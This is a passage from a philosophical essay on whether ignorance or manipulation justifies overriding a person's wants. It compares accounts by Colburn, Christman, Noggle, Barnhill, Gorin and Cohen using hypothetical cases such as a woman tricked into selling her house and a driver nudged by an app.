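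Critics such as the economist Robert Sugden doubt that anyone can work out what people would prefer if they were well informed, since people's actual choices are often consistent with several answers. Fumagalli replies that a partial answer is often available. He draws on the economist Douglas Bernheim, who treats a choice as a mistake only if the person's beliefs about his options conflict with the information available to him, and he would have chosen something else without that error. The drinker who has just heard about the acid seems to meet both conditions. Factual questions with checkable answers can also show whether people understand a choice. For example, a judge could ask Mrs Hall whether the council offers help at home.

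Sometimes a range of prices is enough to tell whether someone wants something. Suppose Mrs Hall would pay £150 a week for help if the person asking mentions her savings, and £250 if they mention her stairs. Nobody can say exactly what the help is worth to her, but if the council charges £100, she would want it either way.

Ignorance matters partly because it weakens the link between a person's wants and interests. For Fumagalli, welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences, so a choice made in ignorance may do nothing for it. Mill makes the weaker claim that a person's voluntary choice is evidence that what he chooses is desirable to him, or at least endurable. It is poor evidence if he did not know what he was choosing. On either view, the cause of the ignorance makes no difference, so the wants of Mrs Hall and Mrs Price are equally poor guides to their interests. But a judge can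 use a theory of welfare only to decide what would be good for the two women, not whether she may impose it on them. Fumagalli leaves to another work the objection that such theories encourage unjustified paternalism.

### Choosing for oneself without the facts

Soft paternalists usually add that an ignorant choice is not fully the person's own, so stopping it does not violate his autonomy. Taylor (2024) disputes this in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*. He understands autonomy as self-direction and argues that people can direct themselves perfectly well while mistaken about the facts.

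He first presents the case for the opposing view, using an example from the philosopher Tom Dougherty. Courtney refuses to store anything that a dictator once owned. Candace asks her to look after some antique skis that once belonged to Stalin. In one version Candace knows this and keeps quiet, and in the other neither woman knows. Courtney's state of mind is the same in both, so if Candace's silence undermines Courtney's autonomy, it seems that innocent ignorance must undermine it too. Similar reasoning made it hard to justify treating Mrs Hall and Mrs Price differently.

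Against this, Taylor describes Seamus, who grew up in Scotland watching Disney cartoons and believes that raccoons are a few inches long. When he sees ordinary raccoons in America, he calls the police to report monsters. Taylor argues that whether Seamus directed himself to make the call cannot depend on how big raccoons are. This argument is not conclusive, because Taylor accepts that facts outside a person can affect his autonomy if they essentially involve his mental states, and the falsity of Seamus's belief is partly a fact about what he believes.

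Taylor's other argument is stronger. On the view he opposes, ignorance of any "deal-breaker", a fact that would have changed the person's decision, reduces autonomy. The existence of a better option can be a deal-breaker. Someone who pays for a branded medicine, not knowing that his insurance would cover an identical generic one, would therefore not be choosing autonomously, and neither would people making a great many ordinary purchases. A defender could reply that ignorance of alternatives doesn't count, but then Mrs Hall's ignorance wouldn't count either, because she may know all about her nephew's home and be unaware only of the other options.

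Taylor thinks deception is different. He compares three doctors who prescribe a drug for high blood pressure to a patient who would refuse it if he knew that it can cause erectile dysfunction. The first doctor knows this and lies to get him to take the drug. The second doesn't know about the side effect. The third knows but gives him somebody else's incomplete list of side effects, because she is lazy and doesn't care what he decides. She would tell him the truth if he asked. Taylor concludes that only the liar takes over the patient's decision, because only she intends to control it.

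So on Taylor's account the manipulator matters again, but because of what they intend and not whether they are blameworthy. Both nephews had the relevant intention, so both women have lost some autonomy, which they would not have lost if a flood had taken the letters.

Taylor thinks that consent requires more knowledge than autonomy does. A patient who believes that nobody should intentionally break human skin agrees to a lung biopsy, thinking that it only involves a tube down her throat. Taylor says that she chose autonomously but did not consent to anyone cutting her open. Ignorance about the event itself or its relations to other things, such as who once owned the skis, can defeat consent, but ignorance of alternatives cannot. If a flood had destroyed Mrs Hall's letters, she would still have chosen autonomously and consented to the sale. A judge who delayed it would need another justification,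 most obviously her welfare.

Taylor's argument also makes it harder to say that stopping the man at the bridge takes nothing from him, because he is directing himself across it. It is surely still permissible to turn him back, so it can be permissible to interfere with an autonomous choice for the chooser's own good. This is awkward for anyone who accepted ignorance as a ground for intervention because such intervention seemed to leave autonomy untouched.

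### After the warning

If there is time, Mill thinks others should tell the person the facts and then leave him alone. In *On Liberty* he lets the state require sellers to label poisons, but not require every buyer to get a doctor's certificate, because that would always be expensive and sometimes impossible. He says the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the thing is poisonous. That is plausible for poison, but less so for the results of a genetic test, which some people would rather not know.

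The philosopher Joel Feinberg, a soft paternalist, would let the state require motorcyclists to attend a safety course but not to wear helmets. According to Cohen's review of Jason Hanna's 2018 book *In Our Best Interest*, Hanna considers this position unstable. The course restricts a rider who would rather make his choice without attending it. If his interests justify that restriction, they might justify requiring a helmet too, and if they do not, he should be free to skip the course. Feinberg could answer that an afternoon course restricts freedom less than a lifelong helmet requirement, but that is only a difference of degree.

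Morriss's drinker has heard about the acid but doesn't believe it is there, so he is still ignorant of it. If he believed the warning and drank anyway, only a hard paternalist would stop him. Hanna doubts that there is a principled difference between the two cases, since the harm is the same in both. Cohen replies that some smokers might reasonably prefer being free to smoke and suffer the consequences to being protected by others. The drinker who disbelieves the warning cannot say the same, because he doesn't think there is a risk to accept.

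Treating all disbelief as ignorance would be dangerous, though. Taylor points out that Jehovah's Witnesses think the Bible prohibits blood transfusions and Catholics do not, so at least one group is almost certainly wrong. If a false belief were enough to justify overriding someone's wants, a hospital confident of its theology could give blood to a Witness who had already heard all the arguments for accepting it.

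Perhaps the difference is that the drinker and the person who stops him agree on how to find out who is right. The drinker would accept that a liquid which burns through the tablecloth isn't punch, but no such test would settle what scripture means. This suggests that people may rely on claimed superior knowledge only where the person they stop would accept some check, and only for as long as the check takes. Feinberg's own rule, which Arneson (1980) quotes in *Mill versus Paternalism*, similarly allows temporary intervention where necessary. With this limit, the person who intervenes is no longer the only judge of who is ignorant. But it doesn't protect a man who thinks the burnt tablecloth is a trick. Most people would still hold his arm, relying only on their own certainty.

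Mrs Hall and Mrs Price are easier cases, because both would accept the letters as proof. A judge could delay the sales until they wake up, show them the letters and let them decide. If Mrs Hall still preferred her nephew's home, the sale would go ahead. Ignorance therefore justifies a pause more readily than a permanent order like the one against Mr Meyers, who already knew the danger. But if the buyer will withdraw tonight, a pause may end the sale for good, and Mrs Hall might wake up, read the letters and wish that it had gone through. The judge would then have to guess what she would have decided.

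## Ignorance of where a want came from

A person can know all about the thing he wants and still not know why he wants it. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film. People who came in with no desire for ice cream want some by the interval. They know what it is and what it costs, so they are not like the man who drinks acid because he takes it for punch. But if someone asked why they wanted it, they would probably talk about the taste, and they would be wrong about what had moved them. (Real subliminal adverts are much feebler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) calls the popular picture of their power almost certainly a wild exaggeration.)

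Several philosophers think that a want like this is defective because of the person's relation to its history. They disagree about whether the problem is that he doesn't know the history, that the want depends on his not knowing it, or that he would object to the history if he knew it.

### Hidden, necessarily hidden and unwelcome

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, which means intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how he makes them. The influence is covert if he is not consciously aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting him. This is close to Ware's condition that the person does not know or understand how the manipulator affects his choices. However, Ware requires moral responsibility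 as well as intention, while Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum require only intention.

Lies are one kind of hidden influence, but a manipulator doesn't have to say anything false. A doctor who advertises her contact details on a health website hides nothing. Suppose instead she is a psychiatrist whose adverts reach only people the advertiser suspects are depressed, at the times of day when they probably feel worst. Susser and colleagues would condemn this as manipulative, although every word of the advert may be true.

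Colburn thinks unawareness alone is too broad a test, because people do not usually bring on their own hunger or tiredness by conscious effort, and only a very austere view of autonomy would make eating and sleeping suspect. He therefore requires the explanation of a want to be necessarily hidden, meaning it would stop being the explanation if the person knew about it. Someone who learns about the frames in the film may decide she wants ice cream anyway because the cinema is hot, so the heat now helps explain her want. Or she may disown the desire and treat it as a craving. Either way, the frames alone no longer explain a want she sincerely holds. Crisp's other example is a brand of cosmetics whose adverts play on an unconscious desire for adventure. Customers would laugh if the adverts openly said that adventurous people should use this make-up.

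John Christman's 1991 test depends on the person's attitude to how a desire developed. Under the conditions Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if he attended to its development and did not resist it, or would not have resisted had he attended. His lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be at least minimally rational. Not knowing where a desire came from is not enough to fail this test. A woman who doesn't know that her love of opera began with a neighbour's radio passes if she would not have resisted that influence had she noticed it.

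Critical theory, a tradition of social criticism that draws on Marx, has a similar test for beliefs. *Ideal Speech*, a London Review of Books review of Raymond Geuss's *The Idea of a Critical Theory*, lists three ways to criticise a belief: showing that it is false, that it has origins we would not accept on reflection, or that it has consequences we would disavow. In *Truth and Truthfulness*, Williams calls a version of the question about origins "the critical theory test". The test is, roughly, whether people who believe that their rulers are entitled to rule would still believe it once they properly understood how they came to believe it.

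Geuss warns that a complaint about a belief's origins is often really about something else. A Marxist who objects that a belief expresses the interests of one class is really objecting that it presents those interests as everyone's, which makes it false. The same can happen with wants. Mrs Hall would change her mind if she learned how she came to want her nephew's nursing home, but mainly because she would discover that the council offers help at home. To find out whether the origin itself matters to her, one would have to tell her about the council's offer first and about her nephew afterwards.

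### Mr Bell stays out for another hour

Susser and colleagues describe how Uber exploits people's desire to keep making progress by reminding drivers who try to leave its app how close they are to an earnings goal. Suppose that Mr Bell, a driver for a similar company, is about to go home at midnight when he gets a message that he is £10 short of £200. He now wants to drive for another hour, and he thinks this is because he wants the money. But he would have gone home without the message, which the company sends because it knows that people dislike stopping just short of a target.

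On the hidden-influence account, Mr Bell's want is manipulated if he could not easily have worked this out. A colleague who has read about the technique and stays out anyway is not manipulated. Susser and colleagues think that many drivers probably understand what is going on.

Mr Bell probably passes Colburn's test. People still want to reach a target when they know it is arbitrary, as when they walk round the block to complete 10,000 steps. If the message would have kept him out even after a full explanation, he is ignorant of why he wants to drive, but the want does not depend on his ignorance. He would fail only if he would have gone home after hearing the explanation.

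On Christman's test, whether the want is Mr Bell's own depends on what he would have thought if he had watched it develop. If he is behind with the rent and glad of anything that keeps him driving, he would not have resisted, and the want is his own. If he thinks the company has no business playing on his weaknesses, he would have resisted, and the want is not his own. He may therefore fail Christman's test and pass Colburn's, because he would have resented the message but yielded to it.

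The smoker who asked his sister to cure him by secret means is the reverse case. Her story about a friend's illness worked only because he did not know she had invented it, so his new distaste for cigarettes has a covert explanation. Yet he would not have resisted, since he had asked for something of the kind. Colburn mentions in a note that a person who cannot change his own wants openly might let an expert in covert methods change them, and says that the decision to use those methods would not be covert. This leaves it unclear whether the smoker's distaste counts as independent, since he knows that his sister caused it but not how.

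The tests also differ in what an official would have to find out. She can learn what Mr Bell knew by asking him. She can often apply Colburn's test by telling him about the message and seeing whether he still wants to drive. Christman's test is harder to apply, because it concerns what Mr Bell would have thought while the want was forming, and the want may now colour his opinion of how he got it. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman raises the more general concern that accounts of autonomy built on self-reflection seem to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. A person may also object to how a want was formed without objecting to the want itself, as when a pianist hates the way a harsh teacher made her practise but still loves to play.

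Mr Meyers's case shows how much can depend on Christman's condition about reflection. Mr Meyers presumably knew that the professionals around him blamed the influence of his son, KF, and he still wanted to live with him. If so, the influence did not need to be hidden to affect him, and Colburn's test gives no reason to discount the want. Christman's test gives a reason only if the relationship with KF inhibited Mr Meyers's reflection. Hayden believed roughly that, but the psychiatrist's findings make it doubtful.

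### Colburn's argument

Colburn offers the most explicit argument that a hidden origin costs a person autonomy. It runs as follows:

1. Autonomy consists in deciding for oneself what is valuable and living in accordance with that decision.
2. A person decides for herself only if she would judge, on reflection, that what she pursues is valuable (endorsement), and only if nothing undermines the claim that this judgement is her own (independence).
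3. When a person decides for herself, the reasons she gives for a commitment normally form part of the explanation that anyone else would give for it.
4. When an influence is covert, her reasons do no explanatory work, and what does explain her commitment is something she cannot know about while it remains the explanation.
5. So she is not deciding for herself, her commitment lacks independence, and she is less autonomous with respect to it.

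Colburn illustrates the third step with a harpist who says he plays because he set out years ago to master the instrument. An observer explaining his commitment will mention the same ambition. But if a brainwashed recruit says she joined a cult because she had seen the light, an observer will not simply accept that explanation.

The fourth step brings in necessary ignorance, but the reasoning seems to apply to ordinary ignorance too. Mr Bell says that he is staying out for the money, and an observer who knows that he would otherwise have gone home with £190 will not accept that explanation. The reasons he gives differ from the real ones, just as they do in the cinema case, although his want does not depend on his ignorance. Colburn could reply that Mr Bell is merely mistaken about himself. Mr Bell could correct the mistake and still want to reach £200 for the same reason as before, whereas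 the cinema-goer, once she learns why she wants ice cream, needs some other reason to want it. That is a fair answer, but it makes the argument depend on whether a person could keep a want after learning where it came from, and much less on whether the person's own account of it is true.

Colburn has another reason for not requiring people to know where their wants came from. A gifted geneticist who also plays the piano may devote her life to curing cancer without ever consciously weighing it against music. It would be absurd to call her life less autonomous because she never examined the choice. (He also admits that he has given only a small and indirect argument for his conception of autonomy, so anyone who rejects the first step can reject the rest.)

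A want can fail Colburn's test even if no other person influenced it. The fox's does, though Ware's account protected it, because the fox can't keep saying he is indifferent to the grapes because they are sour once he realises that he believes them sour only because he can't reach them. A fox who deliberately trained himself to stop wanting what he could not have would pass. The social theorist Jon Elster calls this character planning, and Colburn's main aim is to explain why it is more respectable than sour grapes. Enoch thinks Elster's contrast between conscious and unconscious adaptation is oversimplified but has some truth in it.

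Susser and colleagues also think that hidden influence reduces autonomy, even if knowing about it would not have changed the want. It can lead people towards ends they have not chosen and make them act for reasons that are not authentically theirs. Influence that is kindly meant still does this harm. If a man's lifelong bad habit vanished one morning, he would be pleased, but he might also be confused and suspicious about what had changed him. They accept that a large enough benefit can justify the harm, for example when manipulation is the only way to save someone's life.

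*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to them, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so only empirical work can show whether a manipulative technology reduces its users' autonomy. The case in which Mr Bell is behind with his rent supports this. He would have welcomed the message and acted on it if he had known about it, so it is hard to say what he lost by not knowing.

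### Wants about wants

On Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account, a desire's history doesn't affect whether it is autonomous. People have desires, such as wanting a cigarette, and higher-order desires about them, such as wishing not to want the cigarette. As Enoch summarises the view, a desire may not be autonomous if the person does not endorse it, or wants not to have it or not to act on it. Mr Bell passes this test if he is content to like finishing on a round number, and fails it if he wishes he could ignore the phone and go to bed. The cinema audience passes easily, since few people mind wanting an ice cream.

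But a person can also disown a higher-order desire, so it is unclear why such a desire should have authority over the others. Appealing to a still higher desire raises the same question, and so on without end. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two families of response to this regress. Structural accounts, such as Frankfurt's, rely on how a person's desires are arranged, while procedural accounts, such as Christman's, rely on the process that produced them.

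Colburn discusses an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman that shows why the process that forms a want seems to matter. A woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes, but she also wants not to have disobedient wants. If higher-order desires (wants about wants) have authority, she is more autonomous when she suppresses her reluctance and washes up. Friedman doubts this, and Colburn thinks most people's intuitions point the other way because they suspect that somebody brainwashed her into wanting to be obedient. Manipulation can evidently produce higher-order desires as well as ordinary ones.

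Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, respond by adding preferences about how one's preferences form, which they call preference-change preferences. Someone who would like to love jazz may be happy to acquire the taste by listening to it but unhappy to acquire it through hypnosis. They are writing about AI systems that learn and alter what users like, and they say it is not enough that a person approves of having a new preference. They cite Colburn in support, though they describe the problem as the user being unaware of the process, which is a weaker condition than Colburn's.

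*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) discusses an earlier suggestion that designers should penalise a recommender for changing users' preferences "unnaturally", where a natural change is one that would follow from showing the user items at random. Ashton and Franklin object that some users want their preferences to change. One of the two researchers, for example, dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. They suggest that a recommender able to predict its effect on a user could ask for permission first, much as film classifications warn people what is in a film before they watch it.

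Ashton and Franklin count a change to someone's wants as manipulation if somebody else makes it without permission, even if it isn't hidden. By this definition, the smoker's sister did not manipulate him, but the company may have manipulated even the drivers who understood the message. This test is easier to apply than Christman's because one can ask people what they permit instead of guessing what they would have resisted. But many people have no settled view about how their wants should form until something has already changed those wants. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak preference about one's preferences should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender might first change what a user is willing to permit and then do only what the user permits. They think preferences about one's preferences are more stable than ordinary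 ones, but leave open how hard they would be to change.

### Nagging and guilt trips

Noggle's objection to Ware about nagging and guilt trips applies equally to the hidden-influence account, because these tactics are easy to notice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a teenager who nags his father for a new phone hides neither his method nor his purpose.

Susser and colleagues suspect that most open guilt trips were meant to stay hidden. Once the target notices the pressure, he can weigh it like any other consideration. The person applying it may deserve to be called manipulative for trying, but has not manipulated him. This account fits a mother who sighs down the telephone, hoping her son will think visiting was his own idea, but not the teenager, who would willingly explain his plan to anyone.

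Others say only the intention has to be hidden. Radim Belohrad argues that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield argues that they use methods that let them deny their intentions. The encyclopedia expresses doubt that either reply covers nagging, and the nagging teenager has no hidden intention to deny.

A better defence separates what people do under pressure from what they want. A father who buys the phone after a fortnight of nagging has usually not come to want his son to have it. He wants some peace, and he knows why. This kind of nagging is a counterexample to defining manipulation as hidden influence, but not to the claim that a manipulated want is one whose origin the person does not know, because it has not given the father a defective want of any kind.

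Guilt trips are harder cases because they can change what someone wants. The man whose wife makes him feel guilty for months may end up sincerely wanting to give up his Saturday football, and be able to describe how she brought this about. His want passes both the hidden-influence test and Colburn's. It fails Christman's test if he noticed what was happening and resisted without success, and Ashton and Franklin's if he never agreed to it. English law is closer to these last two tests on this point. In *Re T*, what mattered was whether the mother had overborne her daughter's will, and it would not have helped the mother that her daughter could see her doing it.

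### The woman who starves herself

Tests that rely on the person's own attitudes face the opposite objection, since manipulation may be thorough enough to shape those attitudes too. Enoch describes a young woman in a very conservative society where women commonly go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She prefers to do the same, identifies completely with this preference, and has no reservations about it among her higher-order desires.

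A woman who was raised to eat last, and who fully endorses doing so, passes Frankfurt's test. She may well pass Christman's too, because if she had watched herself learning to eat last, she might have thought that this was what a girl ought to learn. For the same reason, she may approve of how her wants were formed, so the proposal to respect people's preferences about preference change does not help her either. Enoch thinks that her complete endorsement makes her less autonomous. Her want would have failed Frankfurt's test if her upbringing had been less thorough and had left her secretly resenting her hunger.

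One can accept this result. Frankfurt might say that if no part of her objects to the custom, there is no self for it to violate, so starving herself may be bad for her, or wrong, but no less autonomous than her other actions. Enoch finds this depressing because it would mark oppression's "absolute victory", and he would accept it only if there were no alternative. Christman has said that oppression and autonomy are compatible. This position takes the woman at her word about what she values, and someone who holds it can still condemn a custom that leaves her hungry. But if a liberal may override only manipulated wants, and hers is not manipulated, he may not override it even to save her from malnutrition.

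Another reply uses Christman's condition about reflection. If adults punished her whenever she asked why women ate last, she may never have learned to question it, and her lack of resistance would count for little. This reply works for some women in her position, but others will have thought about the matter carefully, using the only ideas they had. Every upbringing supplies some ideas and withholds others, so having a limited set of ideas cannot by itself count as inhibited reflection. Enoch doubts that anyone can distinguish upbringings that undermine autonomy from others in morally neutral terms, and his own criterion appeals to injustice.

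Colburn's test does not depend on what a person endorses, so it might do better. He suggests that the obedient wife's wish to be obedient could itself be an adaptation to the few options open to an independent woman, and says that psychology must settle whether it is. Similarly, the starving woman may believe that women need little food only because the belief spares her the pain of wanting more. If she could not keep the belief once she saw this, she is in the fox's position, and her want has a covert explanation. But she may know that her mother taught her to eat last, and be grateful for it, as many people are grateful to whoever taught them their religion, in which case her want does not depend on her being unaware of its origin.

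Enoch compares the starving woman with one who goes hungry for her husband out of pure love, in a place where nobody expects it. Both women want the same thing and endorse it equally, yet he sees no failure of autonomy in the second. If he is right, the difference must lie in how they came to have the want, and we cannot rely on the first woman to detect it. He allows that people can make a defective want their own by endorsing it later, perhaps after understanding what was wrong with its history, provided the motives behind that endorsement don't have the same defect. A notice in the foyer about the hidden frames would let most of the cinema audience decide for themselves whether they wanted ice cream. Explaining to the starving woman how she came to want so little would probably help her less, because she would judge the explanation by the standards her upbringing gave her.

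## Manipulation as damage to reasoning

When the man gives up his Saturday football after months of guilt, a natural complaint is that the guilt was out of proportion and distorted his judgement. Ignorance can't be what is wrong with his want, because he knows exactly how his wife changed his mind. Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". Hayden similarly found that the relationship with KF impaired Mr Meyers's ability to decide rationally.

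Influences other than argument don't always damage a person's reasoning. A photograph of a diseased lung may put someone off smoking without telling him anything new, and people dress up for interviews to make a good impression, though one day's clothes hardly justify it. Few would call either manipulation. A theorist therefore has to explain which influences damage a person's reasoning and how that damage relates to what he continues to want.

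### Deception and the putative will

In *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), the political theorist Robert Goodin proposed a two-part test. As Noggle reports it, A manipulates B if A's interference is deceptive and goes against B's "putative will", the decision B would have made without the interference. Mrs Hall's nephew meets both conditions, because he hid her letters and she would otherwise have stayed in her house. If she had already been determined to move into his nursing home, he would have deceived her without manipulating her. This distinction is sensible when deciding whether to override a want, because a lie that didn't affect the want is no reason to discount it.

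The putative will is easier to identify for a single decision than for a lasting want. Mrs Hall had always meant to stay put, so we know what her nephew turned her away from. The boy whose father kept football out of the house had no earlier preference between football and cricket, so what he would otherwise have wanted depends on what we imagine his father doing instead.

The requirement of deception also seems too narrow. Noggle mentions a television advertisement from the 1964 American election that showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, insinuating that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. People often cite it as manipulation, but Noggle finds nothing deceptive in its appeal to fear. Goodin could perhaps answer that an insinuation is deceptive if the people making it don't believe it, but that would not cover a cult leader who exploits people's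 tendency to copy those around them, because he need not insinuate anything.

### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

Noggle argues in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) that manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Deception is one way of doing this. A belief should be true, and a person should attend to it only if it is relevant to the situation. A desire should fit what the person believes she has reason to do. An emotion should suit the facts and draw attention to things in proportion to their importance.

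On this account, a manipulator need not say anything false. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill fears layoffs at her job, and Jack reminds her of the risk so that she will be too anxious to stand up to him. The threat to her job is real, but it is irrelevant to which family they should visit.

The same techniques are not manipulative if the person using them is trying to move someone towards the ideals. Noggle sees no manipulation in describing starving children vividly to make a friend care about them as much as he should, or in a psychologist using conditioning to give a patient desires that fit the patient's own beliefs about her reasons. So if the footballer had been leaving his wife alone with three small children every Saturday, and she made him feel only as guilty as she thought he ought to, she did not manipulate him.

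Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, thinks that Noggle's account is nearly right but too broad. She imagines an adviser who persuades a president to invade a country by telling him that it will help him win re-election. The president's motives are far too selfish, and the adviser knows this, but Barnhill regards it as ordinary persuasion. She does count it as manipulation when a father makes his daughter feel so guilty about worrying her parents that she cancels a trip to Brazil, though his real objection is the expense. Both the president and the daughter fall short of the ideals in Noggle's account. Barnhill explains the difference by arguing that excessive guilt, unlike excessive selfishness, typically works against a person's own interests.

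The definition includes the word "typically" because manipulation can do people good. Barnhill describes a nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine. Taking it is in his interests, but Barnhill still counts the flirting as manipulation, presumably because giving in to flirtation does not usually serve a person well. In her 2014 version of the definition, a manipulator directly influences someone's beliefs, desires or feelings so that the person falls short of the relevant ideals in a way that usually does not serve their interests, or probably does not in the circumstances.

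### What makes a lasting want faulty

Most of these examples concern what someone does on one occasion, but a want can last for years after the influence has stopped. Noggle's ideal for desires suggests that a lasting want is faulty if it doesn't fit the person's own beliefs about her reasons. He repeats a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. If Skinner kept wanting to stand there without believing he had any reason to, his want would be faulty for as long as this continued.

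Few lasting wants are like that. People who want something for years usually come to believe they have reason to want it, and a manipulator who changes their beliefs as well as their desires leaves them with a want that fits those beliefs. Mrs Hall's wish to move fits her belief that only her nephew's home will take her. If her want is faulty, it is because it depends on a false belief and would disappear if she gave that belief up. The footballer's want may depend in the same way on guilt he doesn't deserve to feel.

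So a lasting want can be faulty either because it clashes with the person's own view of her reasons or because it rests on a faulty belief or emotion. It can also stop being faulty, which seems right. If a flood had destroyed Mrs Hall's letters, her reasoning would be in the same condition. But Goodin, Noggle and Barnhill would not call her want manipulated, because nobody would have set out to produce it.

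### Pressure and weakness of will

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient does not take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that she needs it, but she agrees because she finds him intimidating and wants to stay on good terms. She could have refused, though it would have been awkward. Faden, Beauchamp and King call this manipulation. It involves more pressure than rational persuasion, which involves none, but less than coercion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most writers who discuss pressure of this kind regard it as one form of manipulation among several.

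The patient need not have been tricked. She may be right that the doctor will be upset, and no more nervous about it than she should be. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, but this doesn't explain what the two have in common. In the 2025 book *Manipulation*, Noggle proposes that both work by inducing mistakes. Trickery leads someone to adopt a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Manipulative pressure leads someone to choose akratically, that is, against her own judgement of what would be best. On this view, the patient says yes even though she thinks she ought to refuse.

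Pressure probably does not always work through weakness of will. If this is the only doctor in the district and the drug is mild, keeping him happy may be the patient's best option, and she makes no mistake by agreeing. Noggle could reply that the doctor has then only changed what it is sensible for her to do and has not manipulated her. This oddly implies that the same scowl manipulates a weak-willed patient but not a shrewd one. The implication is less odd if the question is whether to discount what each of them wants, because the shrewd patient wants to stay on good terms with her doctor and there is nothing wrong with that want.

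The larger difficulty is that weakness of will occurs when someone makes a choice, and a lasting want may not involve a choice. A patient could decide every morning that she shouldn't take the drug and then take it, but hardly anyone lives like that for long. After a few months she will probably have decided that it suits her. Her want then agrees with her judgement, so if it is still faulty, the fault must lie in how she persuaded herself. For cases like this, the philosopher Michael Cholbi suggests a more promising explanation, which is that manipulation can wear down people's resistance to temptation until they form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. An intention formed in that state could last well after the pressure had stopped, and this may be what happened to the footballer.

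### Failing to respond to reasons

Moti Gorin takes manipulation to be influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Shlomo Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, quotes his definition in full. A manipulates B if A deliberately gets B to do something, without coercion, and at least one of the following is true:

1. A believes that B doesn't have sufficient reason to do it.
2. A believes that B does have sufficient reason, but this is not what motivates A.
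3. B's sufficient reason does motivate A, but A deliberately gets B to act on some other reason.
4. A uses means that do not reliably track reasons, such as background music or a powerful default option.

Condition 2 concerns only A's motives, so A can satisfy it without damaging B's reasoning. Gorin gives the example of Jacques, who believes in God and is convinced he would have no reason to live without God. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, gives him the best arguments for atheism. Jacques thinks them over carefully, accepts them and kills himself, as James intended. Anyone who could have stopped Jacques would have had strong grounds for doing so, but could not have claimed that James had impaired his reasoning. If Gorin is right to call this manipulation, a person can acquire a want through manipulation while reasoning well.

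Massimo Renzo's 2025 account, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia, focuses more on what happens to B. A manipulator intentionally interferes with B's efforts to respond to his reasons, so that B either fails to do what he has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. Renzo emphasises that the manipulator uses B's ability to reason rather than bypassing it. This fits Mrs Hall's nephew well, because his plan relied on her drawing sensible conclusions from the post she received.

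It also applies if his nursing home really was the best place for her. She would then have wanted the right thing for the wrong reason, namely that nobody else would have her. The encyclopedia's objection to such theories is that "reasons" may mean many things, including moral reasons, reasons of self-interest and reasons the person herself would recognise. We can't assess the theories until we know which kind they involve.

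### Good reasons that come later

Suppose nobody delayed the sale, and Mrs Hall has lived in her nephew's home for a year when she finds the letters. She is furious with him. But she has made friends there, sleeps better than she did in her old house, and still wants to stay after reading what the council offered.

Cohen argues that neither the process of an influence nor its outcome is enough to settle whether it was manipulative. He thinks Noggle relies too much on outcomes. Freud described a kind of therapy in which the patient transfers to the therapist feelings of love that she once had for a parent. Cohen argues that a therapist who covertly encourages this is manipulating the patient, even if it helps her live by her own reasons.

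That may be the right verdict on the therapist, and Mrs Hall's nephew certainly did manipulate her. But it would be absurd for a judge to move her out of a home she likes because of how she got there. It seems more accurate to say that her want is no longer manipulated than to say that it still is but nobody should override it. A year ago she wanted to go to the only place that would take her, and now she wants to stay with her friends. The trick explains how she met them, but she knows about the trick and wants to stay anyway.

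Her new reasons may also be products of the trick, however. Her house now belongs to someone else, and starting again at her age would be exhausting, so it would be reasonable for her to prefer staying. But if she says she is glad she sold the house, she may be avoiding a painful regret, much as the fox avoids wanting the grapes. And if her nephew has spent the year telling her how frail she is, her belief that she could never have managed alone may also be his doing. Good reasons can repair a want only if they don't share the fault of the reasons they replace. Enoch requires something close to this when someone endorses a want afterwards.

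### A concept without a sharp boundary

Cohen doubts that any definition can capture manipulation. In his example, David truthfully tells Dina that some people who could help her career will be at a party, hoping that she will bring a friend he wants to date. Cohen thinks David does not manipulate Dina if she had asked him whether she should go, but does if he sought her out, knowing that she was interested in him. David gives her the same good reason and has the same ulterior motive in both cases, and nothing in Gorin's definition indicates that it matters who started the conversation.

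Cohen's own theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, treats manipulation as a cluster concept. Calling an influence manipulative means seeing it as operating a person like a mechanism. How well that metaphor fits depends on several features, including whether the influencer gets into the target's head, exploits psychological weaknesses, conceals what he is doing, produces effects the target doesn't want, and departs from what people would expect in the situation. No set of these features is necessary and sufficient. Influences range from clearly manipulative to clearly not, with no sharp line between them.

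This would make the three-step argument about overriding hard to use, because there would be no single condition C that every manipulated want had to meet. A judge could still treat manipulation as a matter of degree and require less justification for overriding a want the more manipulated it was. But he has to either delay a sale or let it go ahead, so he would need to choose a threshold, and Cohen's theory doesn't supply one.

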